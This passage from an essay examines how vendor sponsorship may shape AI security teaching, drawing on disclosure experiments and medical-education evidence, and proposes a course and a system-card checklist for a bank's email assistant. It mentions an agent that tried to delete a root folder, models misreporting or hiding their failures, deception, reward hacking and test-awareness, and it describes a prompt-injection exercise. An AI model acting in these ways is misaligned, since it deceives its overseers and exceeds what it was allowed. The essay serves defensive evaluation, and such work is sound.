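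There is already some evidence that the narrowing has other sources. Eight of Lee and colleagues' developers raised the risk that an agent would break the rules set for it, and a cybersecurity team had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, the top level of a computer's files. The developers' remedies were fewer tools, human approval and narrower tasks, much like those in vendors' guides, but many were design choices that required no purchase. People who build agents seem to arrive at containment because it is what they can do within days. Three of the people who coded the interviews worked at IBM, which sells AI software, so this evidence comes partly from within the industry.

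AI developers also use the insider comparison. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* cites *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a work by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic with a subtitle about how language models "could be insider threats".

### Other people's interests

AI developers have interests of their own. Publishing research on misalignment can make a company look responsible and its models powerful. But saying in an annual report that those models might act against their users could alarm investors. Advice to contain agents also suits developers, because it shifts some of the work of handling a model's faults to customers.

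Developers and other AI companies also influence which flaws outsiders look for. Many invite reports of vulnerabilities, and some pay for them. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, ten accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them, while one accepted reports of hallucinations and six excluded them. Companies gave understandable reasons for such exclusions, including that some faults are hard to reproduce or impossible to patch. But a researcher who lives on these rewards will spend more time on injection than on models that mislead their users, and the findings will later appear in courses.

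Courses on alignment also have funders, often philanthropists who already believe that misaligned AI could be catastrophic. These funders have no tool to sell, but they want students to share their concern and perhaps work on the problem, so their courses could tilt learners the other way, towards worrying about misalignment. Studies of AI risk have sponsors too. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia supported both studies by Saeri's team and reviewed their designs. The researchers state that the bank had no influence on the data, analysis or reporting. Still, the finding that responsibility lies mainly with developers and governments suits a bank that uses AI.

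### Two studies that would test the hypothesis

None of these studies measured the effect of sponsorship on practitioners' AI threat models, and perhaps no study has. Two study designs would help, and OWASP could run the cheaper one using its own vote.

If OWASP knows where its voters work, or asks them next time, it could publish the results separately for employees of security vendors, AI developers, organisations that only use AI, and universities or public bodies. If the hypothesis is right, vendors' employees will rank misinformation lower than other voters do. Suppose that 20 of 100 vendor employees put it in their top three, compared with 70 of 200 others. That gap of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so a few hundred votes would reveal a large difference but not a small one.

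If vendor employees voted differently from other voters, that would not prove that money changed anyone's mind. Vendors hire people who are good at attacking systems, and those people may have favoured prompt injection before they were hired. Comparing voters who do the same job for different kinds of employer would reduce this problem. Following people who change employers between votes would reduce it further, though there may be very few of them. Finding no difference would not rule out vendor influence, since everyone may have learned from the same lists.

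A randomised trial could measure the effect of the teaching directly. It might work like this:

1. Recruit practitioners who need credits anyway, and show them a plain description of a system, such as a bank's email assistant. Ask what could go wrong before offering any list.
2. Have them rank ten described dangers, without labels such as "rogue agent". One would be an agent that hides its own mistakes although nobody has attacked it. Then ask how they would divide 100 hours of work between the dangers, and what they would do about each.
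3. Assign them at random to a sponsored course or an unsponsored one of the same length. Use several courses of each kind, so that one brilliant teacher cannot decide the result.
4. Repeat the questions straight after the course and again six months later, with a different system.

The unsponsored courses should not use OWASP's lists or be funded only by alignment charities. A vendor and an alignment researcher could agree on the questions beforehand, which would make it harder for either to dismiss the answers.

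The number of participants needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose people's rankings of the hidden-mistakes danger have a standard deviation of 2.5 places. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* places between the groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² / *d*² people.

- A difference of one place needs about 98 people in each group.
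- A difference of half a place needs about 392.
- If people's rankings before and after the course have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier ranking cuts the 392 to about 251.

A body that awards credits to thousands of members could recruit that many participants. The trial would need more people if results differed between teachers, because the numbers were calculated as if each person's result were independent. It would also measure only what people say they would do. To find out whether a course changed their work, the researchers would need to read the threat models that participants wrote for their employers over the following year, and many employers would refuse to share them.

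## Does disclosing sponsorship protect the learner?

Disclosing who funded a course costs almost nothing, and some organisers already do it. It is supposed to help in two ways. Learners who know that an adviser has a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias the advice, can trust that advice less. And people who would have to disclose taking money may decide not to take it. Experiments support the second idea better than the first.

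### Advisers who admit their interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can leave listeners worse off. Their experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail, divided 147 students into advisers and listeners. The listeners had to guess the value of the coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Listeners read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

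Listeners guessed the value of jars worth $18.16 on average, and always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the listener was accurate, and others when the listener guessed too high. In one group, listeners saw a bold note under the adviser's suggestion disclosing that the adviser wanted a high guess.

| Average per jar | Adviser wants accuracy | Adviser wants a high guess, undisclosed | Adviser wants a high guess, disclosed |
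|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by $4.00, but listeners subtracted only about $2.67 more than they did without it, so their guesses still went up. Cain suggests that advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, and that they may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it.

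The harm to listeners is less clear than the exaggeration. Individual guesses were further from the truth, but the average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice happened to correct this. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people to estimate the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which they were better at judging. Advisers who wanted high guesses suggested prices $31,351 above their own private estimates when they didn't disclose their pay, and $51,562 above when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. Listeners discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough, and earned 87 cents per house instead of $1.37.

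Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later published the house-price study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). When Sunita Sah repeated it in 2019, advisers again exaggerated more after disclosing. Sah found little or no sign that disclosure changed listeners' guesses or accuracy, but Sah's combined analysis of the two studies did find that listeners lost money.

A vendor's presenter might respond to disclosure differently from a student in a laboratory. The audience at a webinar on prompt filters probably already knows that the presenter's company sells them, so a formal notice may do little to ease the presenter's conscience. People's difficulty in ignoring advice, even after a warning, is more relevant here. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was far too high or too low, such as 422 million for the US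 population when the true figure was 281 million. Telling them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer had no significant effect on how much it shifted their answers. Similarly, a practitioner who learns that vendors helped pay for a risk list may still treat its first entry as the natural place to start.

### Pressure and prestige

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had advisers recommend one of two prize draws to a stranger. Almost everyone in a pilot study preferred the first draw, but most advisers would get a prize only if the stranger chose the second. When advisers recommended the second draw, 53% of strangers took it if the adviser's interest was not disclosed, compared with 81% if it was. Strangers trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but felt uncomfortable turning it down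 and denying the adviser a prize.

In a later experiment, 84% of listeners followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest, compared with 52% when the experimenters told them about it privately. In a version that let people change their minds after the adviser had left, compliance fell from 88% to 50% (Sah, 2023, *The paradox of disclosure*).

Someone reading a vendor's guide alone is unlikely to feel this pressure. It could matter at a small workshop where the presenter also handles sales. The organiser should explain the presenter's commercial interest, and nobody should have to agree to a product trial during the session.

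Online, disclosure may cause a different problem by making the adviser look more expert. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018), some readers of a blog post praising an apartment-finding website saw a bold statement that the website had paid for the post. According to Sah, those readers trusted the blogger's expertise more and were more likely to say they would follow the advice. Fewer than half remembered the statement afterwards. Asking readers to write down their thoughts about the sponsorship weakened the effect, but often left the post at least as persuasive as it would have been with no disclosure.

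A speaker's job title can work the same way in security. "Head of AI security research at a leading vendor" discloses a conflict of interest, but it is also the reason many of the audience came. The title may well be a good sign of expertise, but a learner who reads it only as a credential misses the conflict of interest.

### Doctors reading sponsored research

Perhaps trained professionals handle disclosures better than students and blog readers. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a 2012 study in which Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues gave 269 US doctors summaries of invented trials of made-up drugs. Each doctor read three summaries, which varied in trial quality and in whether they named a drug company, a public funder or no funder. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but at any given level of quality,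 they found the company-funded trials less credible and were less willing to act on them.

Disclosure is meant to achieve this, but the researchers worried that doctors marked down even large, well-designed trials, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2012). Some discounting makes sense because companies have sometimes withheld unfavourable data, which a reader cannot detect from a summary, but nobody knows how much is right. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found that people were more likely to want a new adviser after a disclosure even when they could see that the advice was good. A practitioner who dismissed EchoLeak because a start-up selling AI security had found it would be making the same mistake.

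Two other trials found that disclosure had no clear effect on doctors. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed 354 French general practitioners one summary each, adapted from a real company-funded trial. Compared with no disclosure, confidence in the conclusions was 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale when the summary named the funder (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0), and 0.4 points lower when it also gave the authors' ties to companies. Both differences could be due to chance. The study was large enough to detect a big effect but could have missed a small one. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, also found that disclosing company funding made no difference to how they judged a trial of an invented drug.

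The results may differ because Kesselheim's doctors could compare summaries with different funders, while the French doctors each saw only one. A funder's name is easier to notice and use when readers can compare it with another. The French doctors may also have assumed company funding even when the summary didn't mention it.

### When disclosure has helped listeners

Disclosure has worked better in some experiments. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. In the first, disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers had a reputation to protect. It helped in the second when listeners could punish bad advice, and in the third when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first.

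Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers often knew the range in which the right answer lay, so any suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. Cain co-wrote the original coin-jar study, so he has a stake in this argument, but it fits vendors' teaching well. If a webinar is biased because of what it leaves out, listeners have no lie to detect and no obvious reason to punish the vendor.

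Competition between advisers is another possible safeguard. Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment for *Keeping a Clean Reputation* and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers must compete for clients. Security vendors also compete, but they don't compete to give advice that none of them profits from, such as waiting before deploying an agent.

Robertson (2010) found in *Biased Advice* that disclosure improved people's decisions when they could also get advice from someone without a conflict of interest. Disclosure was also more likely to help when the adviser knew little more than the listener, and more likely to do harm when the gap in expertise was wide, as it probably is for practitioners who are new to AI. Robertson also found that people were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice, so a link to an independent guide at the bottom of a page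 might not get many clicks.

Even a well-designed disclosure can change very little. Sah and colleagues ran a trial with the Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital, involving about 1,900 patients. Before their appointments, some patients received a letter from the hospital stating that their doctor had financial ties to industry worth at least $20,000. The letter came from a third party, arrived early and explained the risks, all features that the earlier experiments support. Afterwards 57% of patients knew about the ties, a good result for one letter, but their trust in the doctor did not change measurably and they did not miss or cancel more appointments. Learners can switch webinars much more easily than ill people can switch doctors, provided there is a webinar on the same subject that a vendor hasn't paid for.

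### Does having to disclose put people off the money?

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested the second aim. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and listeners had to guess the number after seeing only a small corner. When advisers could not avoid being paid for high guesses, disclosure backfired as it had with the coin jars, raising the average overstatement in their advice from 29 dots to 92.

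The result changed when advisers could choose how they were paid. Without disclosure, 63% chose the scheme that rewarded them for misleading the listener, compared with 33% when they knew the listener would find out. The share of listeners who guessed within ten dots of the truth rose from 14% to 35%. In a further experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers, compulsory disclosure cut the share who accepted the conflict of interest from 39% to 16%. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well, at 23%, but listeners in that version were told whenever an adviser stayed silent, whereas readers of a real web page can easily overlook a missing disclosure.

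The United States has tried something similar nationally with Open Payments, a public register of companies' payments to doctors, other clinicians such as physician assistants, and teaching hospitals. A 2010 law requires drug and medical device makers to report these payments, and the register's records begin in 2013. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* counts 667,898 doctors, 362,261 other practitioners and 1,327 teaching hospitals in the latest release.

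The 2025 total was a record, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* (2026). The table uses figures from *Data Overview* and CMS (2025), both published by CMS, the agency that runs the database.

| Kind of payment | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General, such as meals, consulting and speaking | $3.33 billion | $3.92 billion |
| Research | $8.52 billion | $9.50 billion |
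| Ownership and investment interests | $1.34 billion | $1.25 billion |
| **Total** | **$13.19 billion** | **$14.67 billion** |

Disclosure has not stopped payments to doctors. General payments, the kind closest to marketing, rose by about 18% in a year. But a rising total doesn't show that disclosure failed, because payments might have risen faster without it. Most of the money is for research, which depends on the number of drugs that companies are testing. The total can also rise while fewer doctors take anything. If 60 doctors each accept $200 in meals, the total is $12,000. If publicity then deters 20 of them, and one of the remaining 40 signs a $10,000 consulting contract instead of taking meals, the total rises to $17,800.

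The database has no record of the years before disclosure, because companies began reporting nationally only when the results were going to be public. Some states had passed their own laws earlier, which allows a rough comparison. Drexel University's *Two-Thirds of Americans See Docs Who Got Paid by Drug Companies* reports that in three such states, 34% of patients saw a doctor who had taken industry money, compared with 66% elsewhere. Only 12% of people in the study knew that the information existed, so if the laws made the difference, they probably did so by changing what doctors accepted rather than which doctors patients chose. But the study didn't compare the same states before and after the laws, and states that pass such laws may already have had more sceptical doctors or stricter hospitals.

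Disclosure could also backfire. The oncologist Aaron Mitchell suggested to MDedge, in *Greater Transparency of Oncologists’ Pharma Relationships Needed* (2024), that exposing drug companies' payments to doctors may have had a perverse effect on the doctors. For example, a doctor who looks up colleagues and finds that most of them take money might stop feeling awkward about it.

Open Payments has been most clearly useful to researchers, both for studying prescriptions and for letting outsiders check what people say about themselves. Mesa's *Most Medical Papers Didn't Disclose Industry Payments* describes an analysis of 62 trial reports published in two leading medical journals in 2017. The analysis identified 118 authors who had received a total of $7.48 million from industry, and found that 81% of authors had failed to disclose payments. Without the database, nobody could have asked whether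 those payments were related to the trials, and some may not have been.

### What security teaching discloses now

Security has no equivalent of Open Payments, and its disclosures vary with the kind of teaching. OWASP's GenAI Security Project is fairly open about its sponsors and their fees, but it also sells logo display as a benefit of sponsorship. Companies that pay partly to have their names on a risk list evidently do not expect this to put readers off, and the blog experiment suggests they may be right. Disclosure also cannot deter sponsors who are paying partly for publicity.

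Disclosure could have more effect on the individuals who write and rank the risks. If project leaders had to name the companies they advise, which the co-chair's page does not do, some might turn down advisory roles. But a vendor's employee cannot avoid the conflict without leaving the job, and the experiments in which disclosure backfired were those with unavoidable conflicts. OWASP could limit what such employees decide, for example by not letting them settle the rank of a risk that their employer sells products to address. Publishing the vote by type of employer would also be a form of disclosure, and it would not identify anyone.

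Conferences and webinars clearly label some sponsored sessions. But when a vendor supplies a speaker instead of money, the speaker's job title may be the only disclosure, even if the session earns credits. Bodies that grant credits, such as ISC2, are in a good position to ask for more disclosure because organisers want their sessions to qualify.

### A fuller notice

Imagine a vendor-funded webinar on securing the bank's email assistant. A fuller notice would have four parts:

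| What the notice gives | Example | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | "A security vendor paid for this session." | Learners may ignore it, or take it as a mark of quality |
| Presenter's employer | "The presenter works for that vendor." | It doubles as a credential |
| Product sold against the risk | "The vendor sells the prompt filter recommended in part two." | It shows which way the advice may lean, but learners may still adjust too little |
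| Risks and remedies left out | "The session does not cover false reports by the model, or how to compare models' test results." | Untested, but it gives learners something specific to look up |

The last part, a list of what the course omits, is the most promising because it leaves learners with less to work out. When they see only a funder's name, they have to work out how the funding might have changed the lesson. Students failed to do this even when they knew someone was trying to mislead them. Doctors who took the Shire-funded courses on binge eating would have gained more from the sentence "this course does not discuss the drug's potential for abuse" than from Shire's name.

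Every lesson leaves out far more than it covers, so the presenter should not choose which omissions to list. A credit-granting body could instead ask the same few questions of every session on AI risk: whether it covers harm that needs no attacker, whether it mentions steps that require no purchase, such as asking a developer for test results, and whether it discusses when to delay a deployment. The body should send the answers before the session, under its own name, since disclosure worked better when it came from a third party. Somebody would have to check the material, which is more work than adding a logo. Vendors could also get a good score by adding one hurried slide on each question, though some practitioners would still learn of an option they had not considered.

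A credit-granting body could test the notice before requiring it. It could randomly send people who register for the same webinar either the sponsor's name alone or the full notice. After the webinar, it would ask what they would do before launching the bank's assistant, and measure the share who suggest a step that needs no purchase. With about 200 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 10% to 20%. Some of the improvement would come from people repeating what they had just read in the notice, so the body should ask again a few months later.

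## Would independent training do better?

A fuller notice can tell learners what a sponsored course leaves out, but someone still has to teach it. Health services and medical schools have tried funding such teaching in other ways, and have also tried keeping sponsors away from doctors and course content. The evidence is strongest for sending out educators who have nothing to sell.

### Visits from independent educators

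In the early 1980s, two Harvard researchers borrowed a method from drug companies, whose sales representatives visit doctors individually. In academic detailing, a trained educator, often a pharmacist, visits doctors at work and recommends whatever the evidence supports. Avorn and Soumerai reported a randomised trial of the method in *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach* (1983). Two short visits cut inappropriate prescribing of three kinds of drug by 14% compared with a control group, according to their summary in *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making* (Soumerai and Avorn, 1990). Of the doctors offered a visit, 92% accepted, partly, the researchers thought, because the educators came from a medical school.

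The educators began by finding out why doctors prescribed as they did. Telling a doctor that aspirin works well does little good if the doctor prescribes stronger painkillers because patients demand them. So the researchers also produced leaflets for patients, including one with a space where the doctor could prescribe exercise. The educators raised objections before doctors did. At one hospital, doctors believed a marketing claim that an expensive antibiotic was gentler on the kidneys than a cheaper one, so the educators brought up the claim themselves and supplied the studies that contradicted it.

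Later trials give a better idea of the usual effect. *Educational outreach visits* (2007), a Cochrane Collaboration review, covered 69 randomised trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. Visits typically added 5.6 percentage points to the share of decisions that followed the advice, or 4.8 points when the advice was about prescribing. Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025), in *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, found a median change of 4.0 points in the 36 most reliable of 118 newer studies. (They give the Cochrane figure for prescribing as 5.6, which is the figure for all decisions.) The effects varied widely. One programme in Scotland reduced risky prescribing by 1.5 points, while one in Nepal added 48.5 points to the share of children with diarrhoea who were treated according to guidelines.

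These effects look larger than those of drug companies' payments. If 20% of patients were getting a drug, a 4-point change would raise that to 24%, while a typical payment in the study by Carey, Lieber and Miller would raise it to about 20.4%. The comparison favours the educators, because they choose decisions that doctors often get wrong, and 26 of the 36 studies combined visits with something else, such as feedback on each doctor's prescribing. Avorn is also one of the reviewers, and at least one of them worked for Alosa Health, a non-profit that provides academic detailing.

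Visits can pay for themselves when their funder also pays for the drugs. Soumerai and Avorn estimated that a full-scale programme would save two to three times what it cost. A paper hosted by the American Public Health Association gives a lower ratio of 1.8 to 1, apparently for the same early work expanded to 10,000 doctors a year. In Pennsylvania, educators had made nearly 2,000 visits to 716 doctors by June 2007, each lasting about 20 minutes. Doctors could earn a course credit by passing a test afterwards. American Medical News reported a draft estimate that the visits were saving the state more than $570,000 a year on one class of stomach drugs, or about $800 for each doctor visited.

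### Limits on sales visits

Some teaching hospitals tried restricting the representatives instead. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, studied 19 US centres that did so between 2006 and 2012. They compared changes in prescribing among 2,126 doctors at these centres with changes among 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere, which removes any trend that affected both groups.

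Before the limits, each promoted drug averaged 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. The limits were associated with a fall in that share of 1.67 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), or about 9%. Drugs that representatives were not promoting gained 0.84 points.

Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that controlled gifts, restricted representatives' access and had a way to enforce the rules. It changed significantly at only one of the eight centres that lacked at least one of these measures. The review *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* describes a similar pattern for opioids, though its evidence on limits probably comes from a single study. The centres chose their own rules, so the strictest centres may also have had managers who were changing prescribing in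 other ways.

Restricting companies without replacing what they teach about new drugs could be risky, according to an editorial published with the 2017 study (reported in Psychiatric News, 2017). This fits the earlier evidence that marketing informs doctors mainly in the first months after a drug's launch.

### Keeping sponsors away from the content

Accreditors let companies pay for courses but try to stop them from influencing what the courses teach. The US rules are ACCME's *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020). They apply to companies whose main business is making or selling healthcare products used by or on patients. These companies may fund a course, but the course provider must decide how to spend the money. The provider may not share learners' contact details without their consent, put the sponsor's logo in the disclosure, or allow marketing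 in the same room within 30 minutes of the teaching.

The strictest rule bars the company's employees from planning or teaching a course in most cases. They may take part only if the subject is unrelated to the company's products, if they present basic research without making recommendations about care, or if they show people how to use a medical device safely without advising whether or when to use it.

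Sponsors can still decide which subjects to support. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) describes a 2002 study that compared primary care courses run by university staff with symposia that drug companies sponsored directly. In 91% of the symposia, the sponsor had recently won approval for a drug related to the topic. The university courses covered a wider range of subjects, including alcoholism, child abuse and preventive screening, none of which the symposia covered. These courses also took industry money, but it came from several companies through an intermediary, and university staff chose the content. This suggests that control over the content matters more than whether companies contribute.

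How well the rules work is less clear. An earlier version took effect in 2004, and slightly less than half of the medical schools surveyed thought it had reduced bias a little or somewhat. The Institute of Medicine found no studies of whether monitoring courses for bias was effective. ACCME (2026) reports that teachers' relationships with industry are still the most common reason it puts course providers on probation or asks them for a progress report.

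### Would courses disappear without industry money?

The Institute of Medicine concluded that the existing funding system was unacceptable, but its committee could not agree on a replacement. One option was for companies to pool their money under an independent body, which would choose the priorities and award grants to course providers. Some members opposed even this and wanted doctors or their employers to pay for everything. The committee also recognised that companies might give much less if they could not choose what their money paid for.

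Most members thought a sudden end to industry money would be too disruptive. In one survey, the typical medical school said it would drop 11 courses, or 23% of its total, without commercial support. But medical schools had a reason to resist change, since industry provided more than half of their course income. Doctors who attend sponsored events share the worry. Larkin, Pericin and colleagues (2021), in *GPs’ perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry*, interviewed 22 Irish family doctors, one of whom felt obliged to talk to sponsors' representatives because the meeting "wouldn't happen if they weren't there".

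Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested the prediction in 2007, when it stopped taking industry money, which had provided about a quarter of the funding for its courses. It moved courses on site, ended free lunches, cut advertising, hired fewer outside speakers and raised fees for outsiders by 10% to 20%. Attendance stayed the same, and the hospital made the ban permanent. A famous hospital can probably fill a course more easily than a small rural one.

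National figures also suggest that most courses would survive. Pink Sheet's *CME Programs Endure As Industry Funding, Number Of Providers Declines* reports that commercial support fell in 2011 while the number of courses and other activities rose by 3.8%. Commercial support supplied about half of all course funding in 2003. By 2025, according to ACCME, it supplied 22% and learners' fees supplied 54%. But companies also paid for advertising and exhibits, which brought in another 22%, slightly more than the $842 million in direct support.

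In 2025, 7.3% of activities had commercial support, but those activities accounted for 23% of doctors' attendances. The average supported activity therefore reached almost four times as many doctors as the average unsupported one. Ending the support would affect far more learners than you would expect from the 7.3% figure. Vendors' free webinars may have a similarly large reach.

### Teaching learners to recognise promotion

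Medical schools can also prepare students for marketing they will meet later. In *Assessing the effects of online educational intervention on pharmaceutical promotions*, Gillani, Arshad and colleagues (2025) gave medical and pharmacy students in Pakistan a six-hour online course. It covered how promotion works, the local rules, and where to find independent information. Students also watched a film about a sales representative and tried to spot the techniques.

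Afterwards, the 866 medical students and 772 pharmacy students who finished the study viewed promotion less favourably overall. The medical students' typical answer on whether gifts or promotion would lead them to prescribe antibiotics moved from neutral to disagreement. But some answers went the other way, with students becoming more likely to agree that promotion can stop incorrect information about drugs from spreading.

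The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the course caused these changes. The students had volunteered, and the lead researcher taught the course, so they could easily have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. The study also measured their attitudes before any of them were licensed to prescribe. A course might make doctors more confident that marketing does not sway them without changing what they prescribe.

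### What these ideas would look like in AI security

An academic detailer for AI security would visit a team that is about to deploy an agent, ask why it chose its current controls, and return a month or two later. If the team bought a prompt filter because an auditor asked for one, helping the team write a better answer for the auditor would be more useful than lecturing it on filters' weaknesses.

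If an educator costs $200,000 a year, including travel, and makes 200 visits in that time, two visits to a team would cost $2,000. If all the OWASP project's sponsors paid in the same year, their estimated fees would cover two visits each to between 115 and 550 teams.

Finding someone to pay for visits is harder than in medicine. A state that buys fewer unnecessary drugs can see the saving, but nobody knows which employer avoided an AI incident because of a visit. Cyber insurers are the closest equivalent, since they bear losses across many clients. They would want visits to focus on the losses they insure, which might not include those caused by an AI assistant that misreports its own work.

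An employer could limit sales visits more cheaply. It could ban vendors' gifts and meals, allow presentations only by invitation, and make one person responsible for enforcing these rules. The hospital study suggests that a ban on free lunches alone would achieve little. Staff would still need vendors' technical warnings about new flaws, so the limits should not cover those.

Bodies that grant credits, such as ISC2, could adopt something like ACCME's rules. A vendor's employee could then no longer teach a credit-earning session on risks that the vendor's products address. This would exclude many of the people who know most about attacks on AI agents, but ACCME's exceptions suggest a compromise. The start-up that found EchoLeak could explain how the attack worked and leave the choice of remedies to another teacher. A vendor's engineer could show existing customers how to configure a filter,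 without advising anyone to buy one. AI developers' employees would need the same limits, because otherwise they could teach practitioners that containing a model is mainly the customer's job.

OWASP's project already pools its sponsors' money, but pooling doesn't change their shared preference for remedies that customers can install. A better pool would have a grants committee with no members from vendors or AI developers, and would reserve some money for subjects that sponsors don't choose. Sponsors might lose interest in such a pool, as in medicine.

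### Who else teaches AI security, and who pays them

Governments fund several alternatives to vendors' material. The US standards institute NIST publishes a free classification of attacks on machine learning, which it revised in 2025. Its broader 2023 framework for managing AI risk covers reliability and safety as well as security. Also in 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led the development of international guidelines for designing, building and running AI systems securely. An employer can build a course from these documents but would still have to find a teacher.

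The UK's AI Security Institute, another government body, tests advanced models and gives away Inspect, software for running such tests. A technically skilled team could use Inspect to run its own tests, but a beginner would need help.

Publicly funded bodies face their own pressures. In 2025 the US government renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a sign of how quickly a public body's priorities can change. The British institute relies on AI developers for early access to their models, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services helped back its 2025 fund for alignment research. Neither body is independent of everyone with an interest in AI, though this doesn't show that the work of either is biased.

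BlueDot Impact, a non-profit based in London, teaches courses on AI safety, including alignment, mainly for people who want to work in the field. A major supporter has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which funds work on catastrophic risks from AI. The courses can explain why a model might learn to deceive, but a bank's security team would still have to work out what that means for its email assistant.

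Some commercial training also has no obvious security product behind it. TROOPERS's *AI Threat Modeling Next Generation* is a two-day course at a German security conference, taught by trainers who also teach at the much larger Black Hat conference. It ends with a contest in which teams attack and defend a "rogue AI research assistant". The syllabus covers AI-specific attacks, countermeasures and privacy law. It doesn't list developers' alignment tests, although the session on "doomsday scenarios" could include harm without an attacker. A course that learners pay for can therefore have much the same emphasis as vendors' free teaching. Employers who want other subjects covered will have to ask for them, because an independent teacher won't necessarily include them.

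### A one-day course for a team deploying an agent

Here is one way to divide six hours of teaching for the team that runs the bank's email assistant. The team is considering letting the assistant send some of its replies.

| Subject | Time | Main exercise | Reason for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 30 minutes | draw what the assistant can read and change, then list what could go wrong before seeing anyone else's list | shows what the team already worries about |
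| Attacks | 75 minutes | hide instructions in an email and try to obtain another customer's details | few recorded incidents, but one leak could be serious |
| Permissions | 105 minutes | remove each permission in turn and see which tasks stop working | high in both OWASP's vote and its incident data, and limits damage whatever the cause |
| Reliability errors | 75 minutes | check draft replies against the bank's records | misinformation ranks near the top in the incident data |
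| Alignment failures | 75 minutes | read a system card, then test whether the assistant reports its own failures | frequency unknown, possibly severe, and seldom taught |

Incident data alone can't determine how to divide the day. If 20 of OWASP's 6,639 incidents were alignment failures, as in the earlier example, dividing the day in proportion to incidents would give alignment about one minute. Dividing it according to the worst harm experts can imagine might give alignment most of the day, though a bank's team can do little about the worst cases. The 75 minutes is a judgement between these extremes, and it leaves time to teach the few steps the team can take. A team with a more powerful agent should spend longer on them.

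In the session on reliability, the team should learn how little it can conclude from a small sample. If 60 drafts contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 error-free drafts. It should also keep checking drafts after launch, particularly when the developer changes the model.

For the alignment exercise, the trainer asks the assistant to check 50 drafts against customers' records, but cuts off its access to ten of them. An honest assistant would report that it could not check ten drafts. If the assistant gives a false report one time in ten, running the exercise 20 times has about an 88% chance of catching at least one. To learn more about why the assistant gives false reports, the team could repeat the test after telling it that an incomplete check is acceptable. If the false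 reports stop, clearer instructions may be enough for this task, but if they continue, the team has a good reason to try another model.

The session can also include ten minutes on recognising marketing. Learners read a vendor's page about rogue agents and list useful steps it leaves out. They should then read the system card with the same suspicion, since the company selling the model wrote it.

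### How to read a system card

A system card can run to hundreds of pages, so the team should begin with the assistant's job and look for tests that resemble it:

1. Check that the card covers the version of the model that the assistant uses. A supplier may have built its product on an older or smaller model. Note whether the developer tested the model with tools, as an agent, or only in conversation.

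2. Search for deception, reward hacking, prompt injection and actions beyond what the user allowed. For the bank, a test of whether the model admits that it could not finish a task is more relevant than one on dangerous chemistry.

3. Turn rates into numbers of cases. If a model misreported its work in 0.1% of tests and the bank handles 20,000 emails a month, the same rate would produce 20 false reports a month. The bank's rate could be much higher or lower, because developers often design tests to provoke bad behaviour.

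4. Find out who ran the tests and whether the model seemed to recognise them as tests. A low rate of deception is less reassuring if the model often noticed that someone was evaluating it.

5. Write down what the card doesn't say, and send it to the developer or supplier as questions.

Two useful questions about the bank's assistant would be "How often does this version report checks it did not make?" and "How much notice will we get before you change the model?" A large bank could make the answers a condition of its contract. A small firm may get no reply, but it can compare the published cards of two models.

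### Where the team can act and where it can only ask

By the end of the day, the team should have listed the steps it can take itself, such as requiring a person to approve refunds or, if its managers agree, postponing the launch. It should also have listed the steps it can only ask the developer to take, such as running a missing test or explaining a false report.

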